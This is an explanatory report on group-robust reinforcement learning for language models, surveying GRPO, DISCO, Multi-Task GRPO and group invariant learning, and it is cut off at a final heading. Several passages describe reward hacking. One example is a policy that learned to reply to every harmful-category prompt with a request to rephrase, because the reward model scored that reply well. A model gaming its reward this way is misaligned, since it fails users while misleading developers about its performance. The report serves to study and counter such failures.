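# Group-robust policy optimisation for language models without group labels

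## Average reward, worst-group reward and missing labels

Group-robust policy optimisation is a family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward a model earns over all its training prompts. Group-robust methods aim for steady performance across different kinds of prompt, often by focusing more of the training on the kind the model currently handles worst. The most direct versions need every prompt to be labelled with its kind. Training datasets seldom have suitable labels, so since about 2023 researchers have been developing versions that work without them.

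### From prompts to rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, which makes it a *policy* in reinforcement learning terms. A response sampled from it during training is a *rollout*. Each training step samples some rollouts, scores them, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

The scores can come from a model of human taste. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique of that name (RLHF for short) as a pipeline of three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between responses and fit a *reward model* to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. For the fitting step, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences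 through Group Invariant Learning*, use the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_{\text{good}} \succ y_{\text{bad}} \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x, y_{\text{good}})}{\exp r(x, y_{\text{good}}) + \exp r(x, y_{\text{bad}})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. The probability of preferring one response to the other depends only on the gap between their rewards. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response, and a two-point gap to 88%. Once fitted, the reward model can score any response, including kinds that no human judged. This makes it useful but also exploitable, because a policy optimised hard enough against it tends to find text that scores well but means little ("reward hacking").

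For some tasks a program can check the answer, so training doesn't need a reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and a script extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the script runs unit tests. Most recent training of models for mathematics and programming uses such *verifiable rewards*. Because these rewards are usually 0 or 1, we can define a prompt's success rate $p$ as the probability that the current policy answers it correctly.

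With either kind of reward, developers often add a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges the policy for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

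Zheng and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that it preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. The coefficient $\eta$ is normally one number for the whole dataset, so the penalty has the same weight for a prompt that needs a large change in behaviour as for a prompt that needs none.

### PPO, GRPO and the advantage

The classic optimiser for RLHF is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It computes the *advantage* $A$ of each response, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline. PPO then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The baseline comes from a *critic*, a second neural network that predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come.

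PPO also limits how far one update can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two ends of the interval. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.01 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has reached 0.012. Without some such limit, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, maximising the plain product $\rho A$ would lead to excessively large changes in the policy.

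The critic is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and gets its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. For each prompt the policy produces $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

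$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones slightly less likely. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss as a separate term.

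### Prompts that teach nothing

Now suppose all eight rollouts are wrong. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every numerator in the formula. (The denominator is 0 too, and implementations either add a small constant to it or set the advantages to zero outright.) The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is an average of terms that each contain the advantage as a factor:

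$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Because $A = 0$ for all eight rollouts, the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. The same is true when all eight rollouts are right. Such a prompt is called a *zero-gradient prompt*.

Only the part of the gradient that comes from the reward vanishes. If the trainer keeps the KL term in the loss, the prompt still affects the policy by pulling it back towards the reference model, but this effect has nothing to do with answering the prompt correctly. According to Lambert, however, many developers of reasoning models switch the KL penalty off. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

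For a prompt with success rate $p$, all $G$ rollouts receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves a tenth of the time (or nine tenths), and 92% for one it solves once in a hundred. Real collections contain many prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics prompts and found that the answers were all right or all wrong for 51.4% of them. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports a similar figure for a larger model in the middle of training, with identical rewards in 430 of 902 recorded sets of rollouts (47.7%).

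The waste comes from GRPO's choice of baseline, and other baselines avoid it. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* compares each outcome with a historical baseline, so a failed rollout can carry a negative advantage even when every other attempt at the prompt would have failed too. The common remedy within GRPO, used in *DAPO*, is to sample more prompts than the batch needs, discard those whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and continue until the batch is full. This restores the gradient, but it removes the hardest prompts from the update along with the easiest, which is a drawback for anyone concerned about the hard ones.

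Even without a robustness method, GRPO favours some success rates over others among the prompts that produce a gradient. Koyluoglu proves that for rewards of 0 and 1, the total size of a prompt's advantages, summed over its rollouts, is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. A prompt with four correct rollouts out of eight therefore has the largest total, and a prompt with one correct rollout has about two thirds of that. In variants of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation, the prompt with one correct rollout has only 44% of the largest total. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to a lone correct answer to a hard problem, which may be exactly the signal worth keeping.

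### Two things called a group

The "group" in Group Relative Policy Optimization is the set of responses to a single prompt. In the literature on robustness, a group is a subset of the data, such as geometry problems or questions from one population of users. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use both meanings in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* and warn the reader about it. To avoid confusion, this report calls the responses drawn for one prompt a *rollout set*. A *data group*, or *domain*, is a subset of the prompts, or of people's preferences, on which performance is measured separately.

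### Three targets for training

Suppose the prompts fall into data groups, group $g$ making up a share $w_g$ of the data, and write $J_g(\theta)$ for the expected reward on group $g$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training maximises the average:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_g w_g J_g(\theta)$$

The *worst-group objective* replaces the fixed shares with weights $q_g$ chosen to make the policy look as bad as possible:

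$$\max_\theta \; \min_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_g q_g J_g(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of all non-negative weightings that add up to one. A weighted average can never be lower than the smallest value in it, so the inner minimum is the reward of the worst-performing group. (Much of the literature uses losses instead of rewards, which swaps max and min and changes nothing else.) The weights make the objective trainable because an algorithm can alternate between improving the policy on the currently weighted mixture and shifting weight towards the groups that are doing badly.

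Optimising worst-group reward is a special case of *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which trains for the worst distribution in a specified set. The method is called *group DRO* when the set consists of all mixtures of given groups. Other sets can be defined without groups.

An example shows how much the choice of target matters. In it, 90% of the prompts are easy and 10% are hard, and we compare three invented policies by their percentage of correct answers.

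| Policy | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 87.5 | 20 |
| B | 88 | 50 | 84.2 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50 |

A beats B by 3.3 points on average reward but loses by 30 on worst-group reward. In the average, a one-point gain on the easy prompts offsets a nine-point loss on the hard ones, so a trainer who watches only the average will choose A and may never notice its worst-group score of 20. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, make the same criticism of averaging over reasoning tasks, where strong gains on some tasks can hide stagnation on others.

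Policy C illustrates another target, the *invariance constraint*, which Zheng and colleagues define as requiring the same expected return in every group. C meets it and B does not, although B is at least as good on both kinds of prompt. A policy that failed every prompt would also meet it. The constraint alone therefore doesn't measure quality, and Zheng and colleagues combine average return with a penalty on the variance between groups. Ramesh and colleagues start from a softer version, maximising average reward while keeping the difference in reward between any two tasks to at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the strict constraint. To make the problem tractable, they then switch to a related max–min problem, which at $\varepsilon = 0$ is the worst-group objective. The strict constraint and the worst-group objective differ, though they are closely related and people sometimes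 treat them as the same. Of these three policies, the strict constraint permits only C, while the worst-group objective rates B and C equal.

B is not obviously the better model. If users send nine easy prompts for every hard one and all mistakes are equally serious, A has the advantage because it gives more correct answers. One reason to prefer B is that the mix may change, and A loses its lead once hard prompts make up more than about 19% of the total. Zheng and colleagues defend robustness on these grounds, arguing that a policy tuned to average return is fragile when the distribution shifts. Panaganti and colleagues add that uniform sampling is inefficient because it uses compute on patterns the policy has already mastered while the hard tail stays under-trained. This claim about training could be true even if the only goal were a high average.

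The worst-group objective can also do harm. The worst group may consist of prompts with wrong reference answers or problems far beyond the model, in which case the objective keeps shifting weight to prompts the model cannot learn from. GRPO is prone to this failure because a prompt with zero gradient contributes nothing to the update, however large its weight.

### Where group DRO came from

Group DRO began in supervised learning, with image and text classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the setting from earlier papers to large neural networks. In Waterbirds, one of its datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land; only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures have a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly, but only 60.0%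 of those in its worst group.

Group DRO did not close this kind of gap by itself. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to test hair-colour recognition, worst-group accuracy on new data was 41.1% both with and without it. The networks were large enough to fit practically every training example, so even the worst group did well in training and the method had nothing to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group, against 25.0% for ordinary training stopped early. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.8% against 94.6%. The large gain for the worst group therefore required strong regularisation (measures that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly).

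### Why the labels are missing

Sagawa and colleagues had a group label on every training example, and they knew which groups to label because they had made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Someone training a language model on a few hundred thousand assorted prompts usually has no group labels and doesn't know which groups to label.

Group labels cost money because people have to read the prompts and sort them. Choosing the right criterion for sorting is a harder problem, which Zheng and colleagues also raise. A mathematics collection could be split by topic, school year, solution length or question language, and each split may have a different worst group. A policy can perform equally well across topics and still fail on the long questions within every one of them. Panaganti and colleagues argue against relying on ready-made difficulty tags such as "Level 5", because the tagged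 difficulty often differs from how hard a problem is for a particular model.

The groups can also change during training. In supervised learning the training examples are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates the responses it trains on, so the data change with every update. A prompt that is hopeless early in training may become borderline and later trivial. *DAPO* shows a steady rise during training in the share of prompts that the policy always gets right. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries went from identical rewards to mixed ones during one run with Qwen3-1.7B. A label that marked those queries as hopeless at the start would have become outdated during the run.

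Training for robustness without labels therefore requires choosing what counts as a group, which could be a cluster that a network infers, a range of success rates, a single prompt or a hidden population of people. It also requires a way to shift effort towards the weak groups. The trainer can put larger weights on their updates, sample them more often, give them more rollouts or loosen their KL penalty, and these methods affect the stability of training differently. The choice of groups also matters for evaluation, because if "hard" means "solved less than a tenth of the time", accuracy on the hard group stays below 10% however good the policy becomes. Evidence that a method helped has to come from groups defined in some other way, and preferably from prompts the policy never trained on.

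## When the task labels are known: Multi-Task GRPO and DISCO

When every prompt has a label naming its task, a trainer can measure the policy's success on each task and give more weight to the tasks where it does poorly. However, the weights tend to concentrate on a single task, and zero-gradient prompts keep the weights from having their intended effect.

### GRPO follows the commonest domain

GRPO's advantage formula doesn't adjust for the number of prompts from each domain, so a domain that supplies three quarters of the prompts has roughly three quarters of the influence on training. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, measured this effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained five copies with GRPO, each on 4,000 prompts from four domains: mathematics, film-review sentiment, factual questions and science questions. One copy's prompts were split equally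 among the domains. For each of the other four copies, one domain supplied 75% of the prompts and the other three supplied about 8% each.

In all four skewed runs, accuracy was higher than in the balanced run on the dominant domain and lower on every other test set. The model trained mostly on factual questions scored 16.6% on that domain, against 14.9% for the balanced model, but it scored 1.7 points lower on school mathematics and 0.9 lower on science questions. These effects are consistent in direction but small, and the results table gives one figure per run with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

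Their remedy, DISCO (Domain-Informed Self-Consistency Policy Optimization), multiplies each reward by two weights. If domain $d$ makes up a share $w_d$ of the training prompts, and $\hat p$ is the fraction of a prompt's rollouts that are correct, the weights are

$$v_{\text{dom}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{w_d}\right), \qquad v_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{\hat p + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage is then the scaled reward minus the mean scaled reward of the rollout set. DISCO skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the weights.

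The difficulty weight gives harder prompts more influence. If we ignore $\delta$ and the domain weight, a correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-\hat p)/\hat p$ and a wrong one gets −1. With four rollouts, the number used in most of the DISCO experiments, a prompt with one correct answer gives that answer an advantage of 3, while a prompt with three correct answers gives each of them an advantage of 1/3. The absolute advantages sum to 6 for the first prompt, 2 for the second, and 4 for a prompt with two correct answers. In ordinary GRPO this total is largest when half the rollouts are correct, whereas in DISCO it keeps growing as the prompt gets harder. It falls to 0 when all four rollouts fail, because the weight then multiplies rewards of 0.

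Zhou and colleagues also tried two more aggressive domain weights, the square of the logarithm and the inverse $1/w_d$. In their skewed mixtures, the logarithm gives a prompt from a rare domain about three times the weight of one from the dominant domain, which reduces the dominant domain's share of the total weight from 75% to about 50%. The other two formulas both give a ratio of about nine to one, which equalises the four domains almost exactly. Partial correction worked better than full correction. Averaged over three models and four mixtures, the logarithmic weights beat the inverse weights by 0.97 points and the squared ones by 1.27. Most of that advantage came from LLaMA3.2-1B. On the two Qwen models, the logarithm's lead over the inverse was half a point or less.

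With logarithmic weights, DISCO had a higher average than GRPO on five of six models. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 points, with the largest on Qwen3-0.6B. When factual questions dominated that model's training, DISCO raised its accuracy on film reviews from 57.9% to 82.6% and on the MATH competition problems from 22.3% to 35.7%. When mathematics dominated, DISCO lowered MATH accuracy from 43.4% to 41.7%. It's hard to tell which weight produces the gains. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, each weight alone left the average slightly below GRPO's and only the combination raised it, while on LLaMA3.2-1B the difficulty weight alone produced nearly the whole gain.

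The domain weight also favours rare domains when the policy already does well on them. Qwen2.5-0.5B judged about nine in ten film reviews correctly whatever the mixture, yet the domain weight still favours film reviews whenever they are scarce. To help weak tasks, the weights have to depend on how well the policy is doing on each task.

### Weights that respond to performance

Multi-Task GRPO, which Ramesh and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets its weights that way. Its starting point is the softened form of the invariance constraint, written here for $K$ tasks:

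$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_k(\theta) - J_j(\theta)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } k, j$$

Ramesh and colleagues then replace the constraints with a penalty on unequal task weights $q$:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_k q_k J_k(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\Omega(q), \qquad \Omega(q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

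If the weights start out equal and a small amount $a$ moves from a better task to a worse one, the sum falls by $a$ times the gap between their rewards, and the penalty rises by $\varepsilon a$. The move lowers the total only if the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, so differences smaller than this tolerance don't change the weights.

The basic algorithm treats the strict case, $\varepsilon = 0$, in which the penalty disappears. It gives each task a score $\xi_k$ and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, $q_k = e^{\xi_k} / \sum_j e^{\xi_j}$, which keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Each training step updates the policy on the weighted mixture of tasks and then adjusts the scores:

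$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, q_k\,(J_k - \bar J), \qquad \bar J = \sum_j q_j J_j$$

If three equally weighted tasks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.6. The first task's score therefore falls by $0.1\beta$, the second doesn't change, and the third rises by $0.1\beta$. The next batch contains more of the third task.

### Why the GRPO loss cannot set the weights

Group DRO for classifiers raises the weight of the group with the highest training loss, which works because a classifier's loss is high when it performs badly. GRPO's loss doesn't track performance in this way, because a zero-gradient prompt contributes zero to the objective whether its rollouts are all wrong or all right. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a task the policy fails completely can therefore have the same loss as one it has mastered.

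Even when a prompt's rollouts have mixed results, the value of the GRPO loss is useless for ranking tasks. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so the advantages in a rollout set always sum to zero. Before the first update on a batch, the probability ratio is 1 for every token, so the reward part of the objective is zero whatever the success rate. The gradient is still useful, but Multi-Task GRPO ranks tasks by mean reward instead of by loss.

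Averaging the absolute values of the advantages keeps them from cancelling, but the average doesn't distinguish failure from mastery. SEC, the method in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), tracks the recent mean absolute advantage of each labelled category and chooses training problems more often from categories with high values. For rewards of 0 and 1, the expected absolute advantage is twice the standard deviation of the rewards, or $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This equals 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at both 10% and 90%, and 0 at both 0% and 100%.

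That is deliberate in SEC, because Chen and colleagues want the problems from which the policy is learning fastest. They tested it on nine categories, covering three kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. In Countdown the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, in Zebra puzzles it works out who owns what from a list of clues, and in ARC it infers a rule from three examples. (This ARC is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, not the dataset with the same abbreviation that DISCO uses for science questions.) Compared with random sampling, SEC raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on harder puzzles than it had trained on from 25.4% to 31.2% for Zebra, from 25.1% to 32.7% for ARC and from 41.8% to 42.8% for Countdown. So a good curriculum can help several tasks at once, but SEC gives a task at 10% accuracy no more weight than one at 90%, and it gives almost none to a task near zero.

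### The collapse onto one task

Strict worst-task training has the opposite fault. For a fixed policy, $\sum_k q_k J_k$ is smallest when all the weight is on the worst task, so the weights become more lopsided as the algorithm gets closer to solving this inner problem. The softmax speeds this up because a task's weight relative to the others grows exponentially when its score grows steadily. In a run by Ramesh and colleagues with medium-difficulty Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles, the weight of the current worst task rose quickly towards one and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps, and both worst-task and average accuracy were low at the end.

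One fix is to shrink all the scores towards zero at every step, which pulls the weights back towards equality regardless of which tasks most need improvement. On three tasks, strong shrinkage gave about the same worst-task accuracy as the method Ramesh and colleagues eventually chose, and a higher average. On nine tasks, the same setting gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO, a baseline with no task weights.

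The chosen method also considers whether a task is still improving. It replaces the reward $J_k$ in the score update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k, \qquad I_k = J_{\text{GRPO},k}(\theta_{t+1}) - J_{\text{GRPO},k}(\theta_t)$$

where $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest policy update. Suppose two tasks both have a reward of 0.3, one has just improved by 0.05 and the other has stalled. With $\lambda = 0.2$ their signals are 0.11 and 0.06, so weight moves to the stalled task. A large $\lambda$ brings the rule back towards strict worst-task training. A small one favours tasks that are making little progress, whatever their level.

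The formula comes from finding the policy update that does best on the worst mixture of tasks, counting both improvement and current reward and penalising long steps. For given weights, the best direction is the weighted sum of the task gradients. To adjust the weights exactly, the algorithm would need the inner product of that direction with each task's gradient, which takes a lot of compute and is noisy for a large model. To a first approximation, though, the inner product is proportional to how much the step improves performance on that task, so the algorithm measures the improvement instead.

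Because $I_k$ uses the GRPO objective, it has the same ambiguity as the loss. A task with only right answers and a task with only wrong ones both show no improvement. The reward term distinguishes them, but a very small $\lambda$ gives that term little weight.

### Keeping the proportions after filtering

Suppose the algorithm gives two tasks equal weight, but 80% of the prompts from the first task produce no gradient, compared with 20% from the second. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the prompts that do produce a gradient. Something similar happens in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, where ARC has far more zero-gradient prompts than Zebra.

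Discarding and replacing such prompts is called *dynamic sampling*. *DAPO* added five changes to GRPO one after another while training Qwen2.5-32B, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling was added last and produced the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. It requires more rollouts per step, but *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed because the policy needed fewer steps.

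Other work has found dynamic sampling less reliable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement and still required extra computation. It suggests that the filter can remove correct responses and leave inferior ones to compare. This explanation doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops each rollout set as a whole.

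*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more convincingly that training loses the hardest prompts. Because every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, training narrows to problems of medium difficulty. With DAPO's 16 rollouts, a prompt that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts passes the filter only 15% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts more rollouts, while *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter and increases the advantage of the rare correct answers that pass it.

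With several tasks, the filter also over-represents tasks with few zero-gradient prompts in the batch. Multi-Task GRPO corrects this with a sampler that enforces the task proportions after filtering. The sampler draws a target number of prompts for each task according to the weights $q$. It generates rollouts, discards the zero-gradient prompts, counts what remains, and draws more prompts for any task below its target, up to a fixed number of rounds. To reduce the number of rounds, it tracks the fraction $f_k$ of each task's prompts that the filter has been discarding and oversamples the task by a factor of $1/(1-f_k)$, capped at 5.

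The correction matters most for the tasks that need improvement. When Ramesh and colleagues kept the filtering but stopped enforcing the proportions, the algorithm raised ARC's average weight to 0.63 to compensate, yet ARC supplied only 36% of the batch. With the proportions enforced, ARC had a weight of 0.43 and supplied 43% of the batch, and its accuracy was 64.8% instead of 62.4%.

Even exact proportions don't guarantee equal influence, since some tasks produce much larger gradients than others. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, warn against naively mixing datasets and call for correcting the gradients themselves.

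### What the experiments found

Ramesh and colleagues compared the full method with GRPO, DAPO and versions of both that use SEC to choose tasks. The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B for 720 steps on the medium versions of Countdown, Zebra and ARC. Multi-Task GRPO beat every baseline on worst-task accuracy by about six points or more, and it had a higher average too. Accuracies in percent, including versions with only one of the two components, were as follows:

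| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with the new sampler and equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 58.8 | above DAPO |

The adaptive weights alone helped the worst task but lowered the average by eight points. The sampler alone, with each task fixed at a third of the batch, accounts for 24 of the 28 points by which the full method beats GRPO on the worst task. So most of the gain came from filling the batch with useful prompts in fixed proportions, and the adaptive weights added about four points. Those four points may not be far outside the noise, because GRPO's worst-task accuracy is 34.5% rather than 30.3% in a separate comparison at 80 hours of training, by which time GRPO has also finished its 720 steps.

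The gain in speed is clearer. Each step of Multi-Task GRPO took about 10% longer than a DAPO step because of the extra sampling, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ it reached 50% on the worst task after 38.6 hours, compared with 98.0 hours for DAPO. DAPO, with and without SEC, kept favouring Countdown after the policy had become good at it, with little further improvement on that task. Multi-Task GRPO shifted weight from Countdown to Zebra as their relative performance changed.

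The three-task setting used a generous 72 rollouts per prompt, enough for a prompt with a 1% success rate to produce a gradient about half the time.

The second experiment covered the easy, medium and hard versions of all three puzzles and used eight rollouts per prompt. With $\lambda = 1.2$, worst-task accuracy reached 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Training on one puzzle family at a time did worse, reaching 41.1% with the best ordering, and accuracy on earlier families fell when training moved to later ones.

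The effect of $\lambda$ is clearest in this experiment, where raising it from 0.1 to 1.2 steadily improved the worst task, hard Zebra, and lowered the average. At the low end, the hard tasks as a class did better than under DAPO, while the easy ones did worse. A large $\lambda$ therefore suits a trainer who wants to raise worst-task performance as far as possible, and a small one suits a trainer who wants progress spread over the difficult tasks. No single value suits every mixture, because 0.25 gave the better worst-task result in the first experiment and 1.2 did in the second.

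The third experiment moved to a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it for 150 steps on a more varied mixture of MATH problems, ARC puzzles, and chemistry and physics questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark. Accuracy on ARC, the weakest task, was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO, 33.1% with Multi-Task GRPO at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 37.6% at $\lambda = 0.2$. The larger $\lambda$ again lowered average accuracy somewhat. Multi-Task GRPO reached DAPO's final 25% on ARC in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3.

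Ramesh and colleagues also trained OLMo-3-7B on four sciences from SciKnowEval, where Multi-Task GRPO again had the highest worst-task accuracy, at 45.8%. They took each method's figure from the step at which its worst-task accuracy peaked. This favours the baselines, because several of them had declined by the end of training and Multi-Task GRPO had not.

### Where the guarantee stops

The objective covers only the tasks in the training mixture. The weighting rule cannot detect weaknesses on other tasks, and Ramesh and colleagues leave robustness to those tasks for future work. The rule also cannot detect weaknesses within a task. If the policy fails on one type of Zebra puzzle and does well on the rest, the rule uses only the average for Zebra.

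The method also relies on verifiable rewards, and Ramesh and colleagues describe its behaviour without them as an open question. It sets task weights by comparing rewards across tasks, which makes sense when an average reward of 0.3 means roughly three correct answers in ten on every task. A reward model might score legal advice lower than poetry, and the algorithm would then shift weight to legal advice even if the policy handled both equally well.

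All three methods take the labels as given. Zhou and colleagues say ambiguous and overlapping domains remain an unsolved problem for DISCO. Chen and colleagues have not tried SEC with automatically inferred categories, but they suggest forming them by clustering the problems' embeddings, the numerical vectors a language model uses to represent text.

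## Inferring two groups during PPO: group invariant learning

Clustering prompts by their embeddings would sort them by subject matter. Zheng and colleagues had already tried sorting the data by how well the policy is doing on it, which also needs no labels. Their method, group invariant learning, runs inside PPO and infers an easier and a harder group during training. They presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations and, as far as they knew, were the first to bring group invariance into reinforcement learning. The experiments date from 2023 and use Llama 2 7B, which is several generations old, so the mechanism is of more interest today than the scores.

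The method addresses PPO's tendency to gain reward on prompts where it is easy to get, at the expense of harder prompts. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the policy learned to give the same reply to every prompt in the harmful category, because the reward model scored that reply well. A user asks whether it is all right to have a peanut butter sandwich when a colleague has a peanut allergy, and the policy replies that it doesn't understand the question and asks the user to rephrase it.

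### A classifier that looks for the widest gap

Call a prompt together with one rollout a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. Zheng and colleagues add a small classifier to the last layer of PPO's critic, and for each trajectory it outputs a probability $p_\phi(g \mid \tau)$ of belonging to group $g$. The critic is a natural place for it because the critic already estimates *returns* (a return is the total reward from some token onwards). With these soft assignments, the return of a group is a weighted average over the batch:

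$$R_g = \frac{\sum_i p_\phi(g \mid \tau_i)\, R(\tau_i)}{\sum_i p_\phi(g \mid \tau_i)}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ measures how well a trajectory went. In the paper it is $\sum_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) R_t$, the sum over tokens of the policy's probability for each token times the return from that token onwards.

The classifier and the policy have opposed objectives:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2) \qquad\qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

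For two groups, the variance is $(R_1 - R_2)^2/4$. The classifier learns the division that most violates the invariance constraint, and the policy is then trained to achieve a high return while keeping that violation small. Each iteration samples fresh trajectories, classifies them, computes the two group returns, and updates the policy, then the critic and its classifier. The method builds on environment inference, a technique for image and text classifiers that trains a reference model first and then divides the data. Repeating the division suits reinforcement learning better because the trajectories change with every update.

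Suppose a batch contains two trajectories about cooking, with returns of 0.9 and 0.3, and two about law, with returns of 0.8 and 0.2. Grouping them by subject gives mean returns of 0.6 and 0.5, and the variance between the groups is 0.0025. Grouping them by high and low return gives means of 0.85 and 0.25 and a variance of 0.09, 36 times as large. So the classifier will learn the second grouping if it can predict returns at all.

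In the dialogue experiment, reward on one inferred group rose quickly and fluctuated a lot, while reward on the other rose slowly and more steadily. The variance penalty narrowed the gap between them.

### A KL penalty that depends on the group

Zheng and colleagues use the inferred groups a second time, to vary the strength of the KL penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\, p_\phi(g_{\text{high}} \mid x, y)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

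where $g_{\text{high}}$ is the better-performing group. Take their coefficient, $\eta = 0.05$, and two responses whose KL divergence from the reference model is 10. The ordinary penalty is 0.5 for both. If the classifier gives the first response a 90% chance of belonging to the better group, its penalty is 0.45, and if it gives the second a 10% chance, its penalty is only 0.05. The second response could move nine times as far from the reference model for the same cost.

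Zheng and colleagues reason that a single coefficient strong enough for the outliers is too strong for difficult data. They expect reward hacking mainly where reward is already high, so they keep the penalty close to full strength there. They relax it on the harder data so the policy can try responses the reference model would rarely produce.

The paper describes the penalty on the better group as larger, but it is larger only relative to the other group's. Because the adaptive penalty multiplies $\eta$ by a probability, which can't exceed 1, it is never stronger than a fixed penalty with the same $\eta$. The method loosens the constraint everywhere, and most of all on the hard data. Some of its benefit might come simply from a weaker penalty, which a smaller fixed coefficient would also provide. A plot of reward against KL divergence is evidence to the contrary, since the adaptive version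 earns more reward at the same distance from the reference model. But the plot measures reward with the reward model's own score, and the usual reason for a KL penalty is that this score becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the reference model.

### Whether low scores can be trusted

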